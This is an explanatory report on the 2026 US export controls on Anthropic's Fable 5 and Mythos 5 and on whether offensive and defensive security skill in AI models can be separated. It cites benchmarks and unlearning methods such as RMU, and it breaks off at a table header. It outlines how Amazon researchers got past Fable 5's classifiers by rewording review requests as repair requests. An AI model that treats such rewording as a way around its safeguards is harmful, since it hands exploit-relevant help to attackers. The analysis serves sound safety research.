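# Removing dangerous capabilities from AI security tools, and independent expert review of restricted models

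## The Fable 5 dispute and the terms it turns on

AI security tools are AI models, and products built on them, that find flaws in software and help people repair them. The same skill helps attackers, who begin by looking for the same flaws. Developers and governments have tried several ways of preventing attacks while keeping the defensive use. They can try to train the dangerous skill out of a model, block certain requests, or limit who may use the model. Someone then has to check that the chosen method works, which is hard when few people may see the model or the evidence against it.

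Both problems came into public dispute in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, is the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask, and that every AI model needs to be able to help defenders in this way. If she is right, removing the behaviour would make the model worse at defence.

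### Basic terms

Suppose a company runs a web program that lets customers download their invoices by typing a file name. The program never checks the name, so a customer can type the name of another file and receive it. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is working code or input that uses a vulnerability to do what the attacker wants, such as a request that returns the company's staff password file. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, in this case perhaps a single line of code that refuses any file outside the customer's own folder.

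Dual use means useful to both defenders and attackers. The company's programmer and a thief could each give a model the invoice program's code and ask it to find the security flaws. The programmer would use the answer to write a patch, and the thief would use the same answer to write an exploit. The request may not show which of them sent it.

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from using a capability it still has. The most important safeguard in this dispute is the classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs and blocks those it rates as potentially harmful. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of asking that gets past a safeguard. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a class of behaviours. Much of the dispute in June was over whether the bypass Amazon had found was narrow or universal.

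### The episode by date

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend or maintain critical software, under a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic withheld it from everyone else because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic said at the launch that classifiers on Fable 5 checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos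 5. According to the company's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

Two days later, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy told White House officials what his researchers had found. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic. POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the administration had asked the company for feedback. Jassy also spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, according to Fortune (2026), stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Axios counted at least five other companies that called officials that evening and the next morning.

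The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. Administration officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. People close to Anthropic say the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models and offered no details of the threat. Both sides say Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke with senior officials by phone that day. The officials say he asked for more time and information and promised nothing.

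At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a one-word greeting every minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

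Talks followed almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026), but the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, after Anthropic added a classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. The controls lasted 18 days, or 19 if counted until Fable 5 returned.

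### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave the official reason only in outline. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the same letter, reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are compatible because Lutnick named the users he feared but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out this gap.

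He acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. He relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the department power over emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. It is doubtful that the power covers access to Fable 5, because users receive only the model's answers over the internet, never the model itself, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

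Officials who spoke to reporters were more concrete and focused on the bypass. A White House official told POLITICO that they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Bessent had been leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because attacks using it could harm the global financial system.

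Other models can find vulnerabilities too, but an administration official's comments to Axios suggest why Anthropic was singled out. The official said that no other model on the market surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first. This partly explains why the two sides were arguing about different things. The officials were concerned with everything behind Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic emphasized how little had come through them. Descriptions of the breach varied even on the government's side. Axios' sources described access to "portions" of Mythos, but officials quoted in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* claimed that the workaround opened the model's full cyber abilities.

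Anthropic's conduct also drew complaints. One source familiar with the government's thinking described a "lack of seriousness", and a senior official used the word "recklessness". Several of FOX Business' sources said the government had told the company that this release would be the first test of a new executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), that part of the order cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing of new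 models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company under a different law. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, connected the two when he testified to a House committee in July. In remarks reported by S&P Global (2026), he said companies now know that his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the order's pathway. He denied that a telephone call had prompted the June letter and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, but did not say what the evaluation had found.

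Semafor's sources said the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this, and Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. When Lutnick loosened and then lifted the controls, he cited the department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks of a controlled item reaching unintended users.

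Four members of Congress from both parties had asked him on 18 June for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of those who took part. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asks whether unrestricted models have the same capability. Kessler's testimony a month later touched on the evaluations but left open the question about unrestricted models.

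### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic disputed both the decision and how the government had reached it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of 12 June, the company complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said that, from what it had seen, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It also said that the vulnerabilities found this way were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company repeated the claim about other models on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon.

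The larger dispute was over how much to expect of a safeguard. The company said, as it had when it released Fable 5, that no developer can currently make a model immune to bypasses. It aimed instead to keep bypasses either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch misuse through monitoring, for which it stored customers' data for 30 days. It therefore expected some narrow bypasses and thought they should be repaired. It argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one such bypass, and treating other companies the same way, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

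Anthropic also pointed to its cooperation before the launch, when US officials, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. People close to the company said the government knew the release date and did not object, and one told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted them to do so through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said this action met none of those conditions.

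Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing weeks before, so it had a great deal of money at stake. Its own statements also give the officials some support. In its launch announcement, Anthropic warned that models of this class pose a substantial risk of helping malicious actors, and noted that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. These statements gave the government good reason to investigate a reported bypass quickly, but they do not show that Amazon's bypass reached anything dangerous. On that question, Anthropic published specific claims that others could test, and the government published none.

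### Removing, blocking, restricting and withdrawing

On launch day Bloomberg ran the headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but the article's first sentence described a model that "will be blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks". Removing a capability is different from blocking its use, and the difference affects how one judges what followed. If Anthropic had removed the capability, Amazon's result would have shown that the removal had failed. A block leaves the capability in the model, and some requests will get through.

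The invoice program can serve again. A user gives a model its code and asks for the security flaws.

In capability removal, the developer changes the model itself, for instance by keeping security material out of its training or by training it further until it loses its security skills. When the model reads code with a missing security check, it does not notice the problem, however the request is worded. A company's own programmer therefore gets no more help from it than a thief does. Anthropic did not do this to Fable 5.

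Blocking adds a safeguard but leaves the model able to find the missing check. On Fable 5, a classifier flags the request and Opus 4.8 answers it instead, perhaps well enough for such a simple flaw. The new classifier of 30 June also reroutes the request "rather than stripping the ability from the model", as Tom's Hardware put it in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. A user who disguises the request well enough to get past the classifier therefore gets Fable 5's full answer.

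With a restricted model, the result depends on who is asking. A Glasswing partner who sends the invoice code to Mythos 5 learns about the missing check and probably gets a patch. Everyone else gets nothing, even if their purpose is harmless. The weak point is the list of users, because an approved organisation can be careless with its access or have ties that the developer overlooked. Semafor reported a US concern of this kind about a Glasswing partner, said to be a South Korean telecommunications company.

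Withdrawal ends the service for everybody and for every purpose. After 9:59 p.m. on 12 June, nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, whether to ask about the invoice program or just to send "hi", as Willison's script did. The thief loses the tool, along with the programmer and everyone who used the model for work unrelated to security.

The June directive was on its face a restriction by nationality, set out in Lutnick's letter, but it became a withdrawal because Anthropic could not tell which users it covered. Sacks demanded that the company "fix" the issue without specifying a method. Anthropic eventually introduced a stronger block, which left the model's underlying skill intact and also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests.

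Removal is attractive in principle because a bypass cannot unlock an ability the model no longer has. But it is worthwhile only if a developer can remove what helps attackers and keep what helps defenders, and Moussouris's remarks suggest that the two may not be separable in the case of Amazon's technique. Her position also raises the question of who, independent of both the developer and the government, should judge whether the dangerous part of a model's security skill can be removed without loss. Anthropic gave her the report, but Amazon declined to discuss its findings in public, and the government did not release its evaluation.

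## Whether defensive and offensive skill can be separated

### The Amazon report and Moussouris's argument

Nobody appears to have published Amazon's report since, so outsiders know it mainly through Moussouris and Anthropic, who both opposed the export controls.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source software with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned the output into scripts that test the patches, through several stages of manual work. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes her as saying that a multistage process could turn such scripts into proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw.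 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case the model itself wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Moussouris starts by saying that the requests were defensive. Her next step, which she leaves mostly unstated, is that a model can repair a flaw only if it recognises it. The defender then needs a test that triggers the flaw in the old code, to prove that the repair works. A model that could no longer recognise flaws or write such tests would be worse at defence. She concludes that nobody can remove the behaviour Amazon reported without making the model worse at defence, and that the same holds for every capable model, including foreign models and open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download and alter).

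The premise that the requests were defensive is the weakest, since an attacker could ask for a fix in the same words. But the conclusion doesn't need this premise, because it depends on what a model must be able to do to answer, whoever is asking. Whether the requests were defensive matters more to a separate dispute over whether Amazon's technique counts as a bypass.

The experiment supports the premise about recognition. Fable 5 refused one request and answered the other, although both required the same skill to notice the same flaws. Its safeguards had distinguished the requests by their wording.

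The premise about tests is also sound, but tests vary widely. Some only show that a function accepts input it should reject, while others come close to an attack. Anthropic mentions exploit code, which suggests that some of the output in the report went beyond harmless tests.

Moussouris does not measure the harm. "Worse at defence" could mean slightly worse or nearly useless, and a developer might accept a small loss to keep a dangerous skill away from attackers. Judging her claim therefore requires a testable definition of successful removal.

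### Removal without loss

Suppose a developer alters a model *m* and obtains a new model *m′*. Let *A* be a model's score on a set of offensive tasks and *D* its score on a set of defensive tasks. Let *A₀* be the best offensive score that anyone can reach with freely available tools, including open-weight models. The developer has achieved removal without loss if

*A*(*m′*) ≤ *A₀* and *D*(*m′*) = *D*(*m*),

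where the second condition need only hold to within measurement error.

The offensive score only has to fall to *A₀*. Reducing it further protects nobody, because an attacker can use the free tool instead. Developers already use a similar baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the thresholds at which its member companies add safeguards. Amazon adds them when a model gives help "beyond other publicly available research or tools" with finding new, high-value vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation.

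Moussouris expects many models outside the reach of US export controls to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she is right, removing dangerous capabilities would provide protection only for those months, while any loss of defensive skill would last as long as people used the altered model.

Whether defensive and offensive skill can be separated depends largely on which tasks count as defensive. If the defensive tasks consist only of repairing flaws that someone else has already located, a model could lose its ability to search for flaws and still score well. If they include searching unfamiliar code for flaws, losing that ability would lower its score sharply.

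### A missing length check

The following C function stores a customer's name in a record with room for 32 bytes, or 32 characters of plain English text.

```c
struct customer {
    char   name[32];
    size_t name_len;
};

int set_name(struct customer *c, const char *field, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(c->name, field, len);
    c->name_len = len;
    return 0;
}
```

The `memcpy` line copies `len` bytes into `name`, and nothing compares `len` with 32. C does not make this comparison by itself, so a longer field spills into whatever the program keeps next in memory. The patch is one line, placed before the copy:

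```c
    if (len > sizeof c->name) return -1;
```

The test offers the function a field that is one byte too long and checks that the function rejects it:

```c
void test_rejects_long_name(void)
{
    struct customer c;
    char field[33] = {0};
    assert(set_name(&c, field, sizeof field) == -1);
}
```

Before the fix, the function accepts the field and returns 0, so the test fails. After the fix, it returns −1 and the test passes. A careful programmer would add another test to confirm that the function still accepts a 32-byte name, since a function that rejected every name would also pass the test above.

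This test triggers the vulnerability but could not be used in an attack. On most computers the extra byte lands in `name_len`, which the next line overwrites. An attacker would first need a way to get an overlong field to this function in a running product, where other code may already limit its length. The spilled data would then have to change something useful to the attacker, despite the memory protections in compilers and operating systems. The attack would also have to work on machines the attacker does not control and may know little about.

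The gap between noticing a vulnerability and exploiting it is large enough for researchers to measure exploitation separately. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 tasks, derived from real vulnerabilities in popular software, in which an AI agent (a model that can run commands and see the results) has to turn a vulnerability into an attack. It describes exploitation as difficult even for human security researchers after decades of work. The patch, the test and the attack all start from noticing that nothing checks `len`, but the attack takes considerably more skill.

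### Finding flaws and fixing them

Moussouris's position can be read as three claims, each bolder than the last. The first, and most defensible, is that finding flaws cannot be separated from fixing them. The second is that writing exploits cannot be separated from verifying patches. The third is that evading detection, controlling hijacked machines and destroying data cannot be separated from defence.

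A defender who does not yet know where the flaws are has to find them before fixing them. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of work with 250 tasks in eight programming languages. The researchers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source projects and gave each agent the code and a description of the threats it faced, but did not name the weakness or say where it was or how many places were vulnerable. An agent passed only if its patch blocked the researchers' exploits and the software's existing tests still passed. The best of eleven systems, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67.1% of the time on a single attempt. A model that had lost the ability to find flaws would not have known what to repair in these tasks.

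Defenders may need more of this skill than attackers. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the example of a file server that builds file paths from what users type. An attacker needs to find only one unsafe place in the code, but the defender has to find them all and cannot simply switch off downloads.

Fixing a vulnerability can look quite separate from finding it when someone supplies the location. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) collected 920 past memory-handling vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. In one setting, the agent received an input that crashed the program and a record of the crash, and only had to write the patch. In the other, it received only the code and a working copy of the program, and had to find a flaw, trigger a crash and repair the flaw. On an initial set of 615 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 82.3% of cases with the crash supplied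 and 19.2% without it.

A developer might therefore build a model that is good at repairing reported flaws but bad at finding new ones. It would still be useful, because programmers learn of many flaws through reports. But it would not help audit code that nobody has examined, and its repairs might also be worse. Shi and colleagues found that a small share of the successful patches were shallow, because the agent had added a check at the point of the crash without fixing the underlying mistake. Avoiding this requires tracing a crash back to its cause, which is also a large part of finding a flaw.

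Willison (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that coding models fix bugs, and security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. The missing length check is an ordinary programming mistake that becomes a security flaw when an attacker controls the field. To remove only a model's ability to find security flaws, a developer would have to teach it to overlook this mistake while still noticing similar ones. The claim that finding and fixing flaws go together is therefore strong for auditing, but weaker for repairing flaws that someone has already diagnosed.

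### Writing exploits and verifying patches

A patch is harder to verify than an exploit, which can be tested by running it. A patch that blocks the known attack may still leave the vulnerability open to others. *PatchBench* (2026) gives the example of SEC-bench, an older set of 300 repair tasks, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3%. The score may mean little, because each task supplied a single triggering input and a patch could pass by suppressing that one crash. The vulnerabilities were also public, so the model may have remembered the developers' own fixes.

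*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tries to close this gap by making attack part of the repair. One agent writes an input that demonstrates the vulnerability, and another patches the program until the input no longer works. The attacking agent then looks for another way to reach the same vulnerability in the patched program. If it succeeds, the patching agent has to block the new input too, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed limit. The system runs the inputs against the program, so neither agent can declare success without a test.

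Across 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a new way past a patch that stopped the original input in 41% of runs. The researchers then tested the final patches against attacks that neither agent had seen. Of the attacks that the software's official fix also stops, the final patches blocked 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for a single repair attempt by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the attacks that the official fix misses, the final patches blocked 62.5%, compared with 42.1% for the single attempt.

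One of their examples resembles the invoice program that let customers download other people's files. The library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and a malicious archive could make it write files outside the intended folder. In 2016 its maintainers added a check that a file's path begins with the folder's path. The check compared the paths as text, so it also accepted a neighbouring folder whose name began the same way. The maintainers corrected this more than nine years later. The original fix passed the obvious test, and only someone looking for a way around it would have noticed the gap.

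Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, found the same weakness in work by AI defenders. They examined 524 periods in which the defender's software stayed unchanged after stopping an initial exploit. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them (18%). This is not a failure rate for finished patches, because many of the periods come from the same working sessions and some capture unfinished repairs.

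These results support Moussouris's point that a defender who cannot think of variations on an attack will accept bad patches. P2Patch gives a rough estimate of the loss, about 7 percentage points on attacks the official fix stops and 20 on attacks it misses. The estimate is rough because the single-attempt comparison used a model that kept its offensive skill but did not go through the adversarial rounds.

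But the inputs in P2Patch only had to demonstrate a security effect inside a test container, without overcoming a real target's defences or working reliably from a remote machine. Verification therefore depends much more on triggering a flaw in several ways than on turning the trigger into a reliable attack. A developer who removed only a tool's ability to build reliable attacks might preserve most of its ability to check patches. The claim about exploits and verification holds for tests and their variants, but it is doubtful for complete attacks.

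### Evading, controlling and destroying

Finding, fixing and testing vulnerabilities doesn't require a program that hides from antivirus software, takes commands from a remote operator or wipes a disk. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic says Amazon's report contained such a program. Moussouris's argument about repairs therefore gives no reason to think that removing the ability to write such programs would make patches worse.

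Some defensive work other than repairing code would suffer if AI security tools couldn't help with these activities. Anthropic places them in the most restricted of its four categories of cyber use because they help attackers far more than defenders, but acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, including evasion. A team testing whether a company's alarms would catch an intruder has to act somewhat like one. But few defenders do this work compared with those who repair code, and they could use separate tools or a restricted model.

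Offensive and defensive skill are hard to separate in practice because harmful programs consist largely of ordinary parts. Backup software encrypts files, as extortion software does, and remote-support tools control other people's machines. Training could remove a model's knowledge of how criminals combine these parts and conceal the result, but it could hardly remove knowledge of encryption or networking without ruining the model for general programming. The claim that these skills cannot be separated from defence is still the weakest of the three arguments against removal.

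### Penetration testing, malware analysis and patches

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission to show where the defences fail. They exploit vulnerabilities, gain wider privileges and move from one machine to another. Anthropic says that who does this work, and with what authorisation, separates it from a crime. Removal cannot take either into account, because it changes the model for everyone. The offensive and defensive tasks are the same in penetration testing, so *A* cannot fall unless *D* falls too, and removal causes a loss unless free tools already do the job equally well. Penetration testing is the strongest case for the broad version of Moussouris's claim, although it is a different activity from the one in Amazon's report.

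Defensive and offensive skill are a little easier to separate in malware analysis. Analysts take a harmful program apart to learn what it does and how to detect it, which involves reading code more than writing it. Anthropic treats this analysis as benign but prohibits help with developing, improving or debugging malware. A model might keep the ability to analyze malware while losing much of the ability to write it. The separation would be incomplete, because a sufficiently detailed explanation of how a program avoids detection also gives a competent programmer the information needed to write another one.

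Patches are even harder to separate from offense, because a patch can show an attacker where the flaw is. David Brumley and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008) that software could compare a program with its patched version and automatically produce an exploit for the flaw the patch fixed. They did this for five Microsoft programs, using patches distributed through Windows Update. Anyone who receives a patch early can therefore attack machines that have not yet installed it.

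The one-line fix to `set_name` reveals the bug it repairs, because anyone who sees the new comparison with 32 can tell that the older version mishandles longer names. If the company's programmer asks a model for this line, the company can install it before anyone else sees it. A thief who asks the same model to repair somebody else's software gets the same line, and can learn of the flaw from it without telling the owner.

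Anthropic says one reason it blocks automatic exploit generation on Fable 5 is that attackers can sometimes build exploits from patches. Blocking or removing that step still leaves a patch that hints at the flaw, and the thief can take the patch to another tool. A fair measure of *A* would therefore have to count both the exploits a model writes and what an attacker can do with its repairs. By that measure, a model that repairs unknown flaws well can never be entirely harmless, though the attacker may still have to do most of the work.

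### Scores for attack and repair on the same flaws

If attack and repair drew on a single skill, models that are better at one should also be better at the other. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) can be used to check this, because it sets three tasks for each of 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real software systems. Companies had paid between $10 and $30,485 for reports of these vulnerabilities.

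In the Detect task, an agent had to find a vulnerability without being told about it and write an exploit that worked on the current version of the software but failed on a patched one. In the Exploit task, it received the details of the vulnerability and had to write an exploit with a specified effect. In the Patch task, it received the details and had to change the code so that the researchers' exploit failed and the software still worked. One patch added a single condition to a line that had let users delete each other's projects. Each agent had up to three attempts at a task.

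| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI (o3-high) | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI (o4-mini) | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom agent (o3-high) | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom agent (GPT-4.1) | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview) | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking) | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
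| Custom agent (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Across the eight agents, Exploit and Patch scores have a correlation of about 0.1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Detect and Patch scores have a correlation of about 0.8, which fits the idea that finding and fixing vulnerabilities are closely related, but this figure is based on only 13 successful detections in total.

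The table is weak evidence about the models themselves because the software around a model greatly affects its score. OpenAI's o3-high patched 90% of the vulnerabilities in Codex CLI, a product with tools for editing code, but 35% in the researchers' simpler agent. The Codex agents also refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, and these two agents have the widest gaps between patching and exploiting. If they refused mostly on the Exploit tasks, part of the gap reflects those refusals rather than a lack of skill.

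CyberGym-E2E found a similar pattern in newer models. With the crash supplied, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired between 83.0% and 87.1% of the 920 vulnerabilities. When they had to find a flaw and trigger a crash themselves, they scored between 39.7% and 67.9%. A spending limit of $10 per task explains much of the spread, since Opus 4.6 rose from 39.7% to 66.3% once the researchers removed it. Agents that triggered a crash usually went on to produce a valid patch, and GPT-5.4 completed the whole sequence in 65.9% of tasks. Skill at fixing diagnosed flaws, however, was a poor predictor of skill at finding new ones. The offensive part of the test required only a crash, so the figures do not measure how well any of these models could build a working exploit.

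Heldt and colleagues compared attack and repair on 209 publicly known memory flaws, providing the same diagnostic information for both tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex, running in the same agent software, succeeded in only 161 attacks but still made 175 repairs. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, succeeded in more attacks (167) than repairs (120). In 20 cases where a program used memory it had already released, Claude succeeded in every attack but only 11 repairs.

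One of the two OpenAI models had 40 fewer attacks than the other but only three fewer repairs. This is weak evidence that offensive skill can be removed without losing defensive skill, because the comparison leaves out the defensive work for which offensive skill seems to matter most. The agents did not have to find the flaws or try variations, and a repair counted as soon as it stopped the observed signs of the attack.

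The same researchers also used five software environments whose solutions were not public, including some with unpatched vulnerabilities they had reported privately, which made it much less likely that a model was repeating a memorized answer. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.600 for attack and 0.217 for repair, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same repair score but only 0.044 for attack. Across all seven systems, the correlation between attack and repair scores is about −0.2. With so few systems and at most ten comparisons for each, a real connection could easily go undetected.

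The results for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, are directly relevant to the baseline *A₀*. It scored 0.593 for attack, almost the same as Opus 5, and 0.315 for repair, which was better than Opus 5. Making Opus 5 worse at attack would therefore have denied attackers very little on these tasks, because they could already download a model that was about as good. This may not be true of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Heldt and colleagues did not include in either comparison.

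These scores are evidence against the simplest version of the inseparability argument, that attack and repair are the same skill, because models can differ greatly in exploitation but hardly at all in repairing flaws that someone has already diagnosed. But the models also differ in their training data, tools and readiness to refuse, so comparing them cannot show how training a model not to exploit flaws would affect its ability to repair them. Testing that requires measuring the same model before and after the training, with tasks that include finding unknown flaws and checking patches against new attacks.

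## Removing security knowledge from the model itself

A developer can try to remove a model's security skill at three points. Before training, it can take security material out of the text the model learns from. During training, it can choose exercises and rewards so that security skill grows less than other skills, or confine what the model learns about security to a group of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and delete that group later. After training, it can train the model further until the skill disappears, which researchers call unlearning.

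Most of the experiments described here concern unlearning, because retraining a large model from scratch for every change costs too much. They compare the same model before and after unlearning, but the models are small and are tested mostly with questions about security rather than security tasks.

### Representation misdirection step by step

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, the model's internal state at that point in the text, which later layers use to predict the next word. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the internal state on some subjects and is meant to leave it unchanged on others.

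The developer first collects a forget set of text on what the model should lose, such as guides to writing exploits, and a retain set of text on what it should keep, such as encyclopaedia articles. The developer also freezes a copy of the model, so that its original internal states can be used for comparison, and picks one layer to work on.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines the target for the forget text as a random direction *u* of length 1, multiplied by a number *c*. The target is the same for every passage and carries no information about any of them.

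Let *h*(*x*) be the internal state that text *x* produces in the model under training, and *h₀*(*x*) the state it produces in the frozen copy. For a forget passage *f* and a retain passage *r*, the quantity to minimise is

*L* = ‖*h*(*f*) − *c u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*(*r*) − *h₀*(*r*)‖²

averaged over many passages. The forget term shrinks as exploit guides come to produce the meaningless target. The retain term stays small as long as encyclopaedia articles produce nearly the same state as before. The weight *α* determines how much disturbance to the retain text the developer will accept.

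Suppose the internal state had only two numbers, and the target were (6, 8). An exploit guide produces the state (3, 1), so the forget term is 3² + 7² = 58. A training step moves that state to (5, 6), which cuts the term to 1² + 2² = 5. If the same step moves an encyclopaedia article from (2, 2) to (2, 3), the retain term is 1, and with *α* = 100 the total rises from 58 to 5 + 100 × 1 = 105. If the step moved the article only to (2, 2.1), the total would be 5 + 100 × 0.1² = 6. Training therefore favours changes that alter the states for exploit guides but barely alter those for the retain set.

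Unlearning can require little training. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model that used 150 training steps of four passages each.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain why this lowers scores. Disturbing the model's internal state makes it less confident about each next token, and it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, and improved it by scaling the target to the size of each passage's original internal state.

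A model treated this way becomes incoherent on the subject instead of answering like someone who never learned it. This could cause problems in a coding tool, because a programmer's own code may resemble the forget set. The retain term protects only text like that in the retain set. A lesson on secure programming has more in common with an exploit guide than with an encyclopaedia article, so the treatment is likely to impair the model's knowledge of secure programming too.

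### The 2024 results on hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most of this research still uses. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions to cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and removed sensitive material. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions, 1,455 are about finding vulnerabilities and preparing exploits, including reading source code and network traffic.

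They tested CUT, an early relative of RMU that has the same two-part loss but a less arbitrary target. CUT compares the frozen model's internal state after "You are a novice at penetration testing" with its state after the same sentence with "an expert" in place of "a novice". It then trains the model to shift its internal state on the forget text in the direction from expert to novice.

They applied CUT to two open-weight models and measured the effects on WMDP and on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on either test.

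| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
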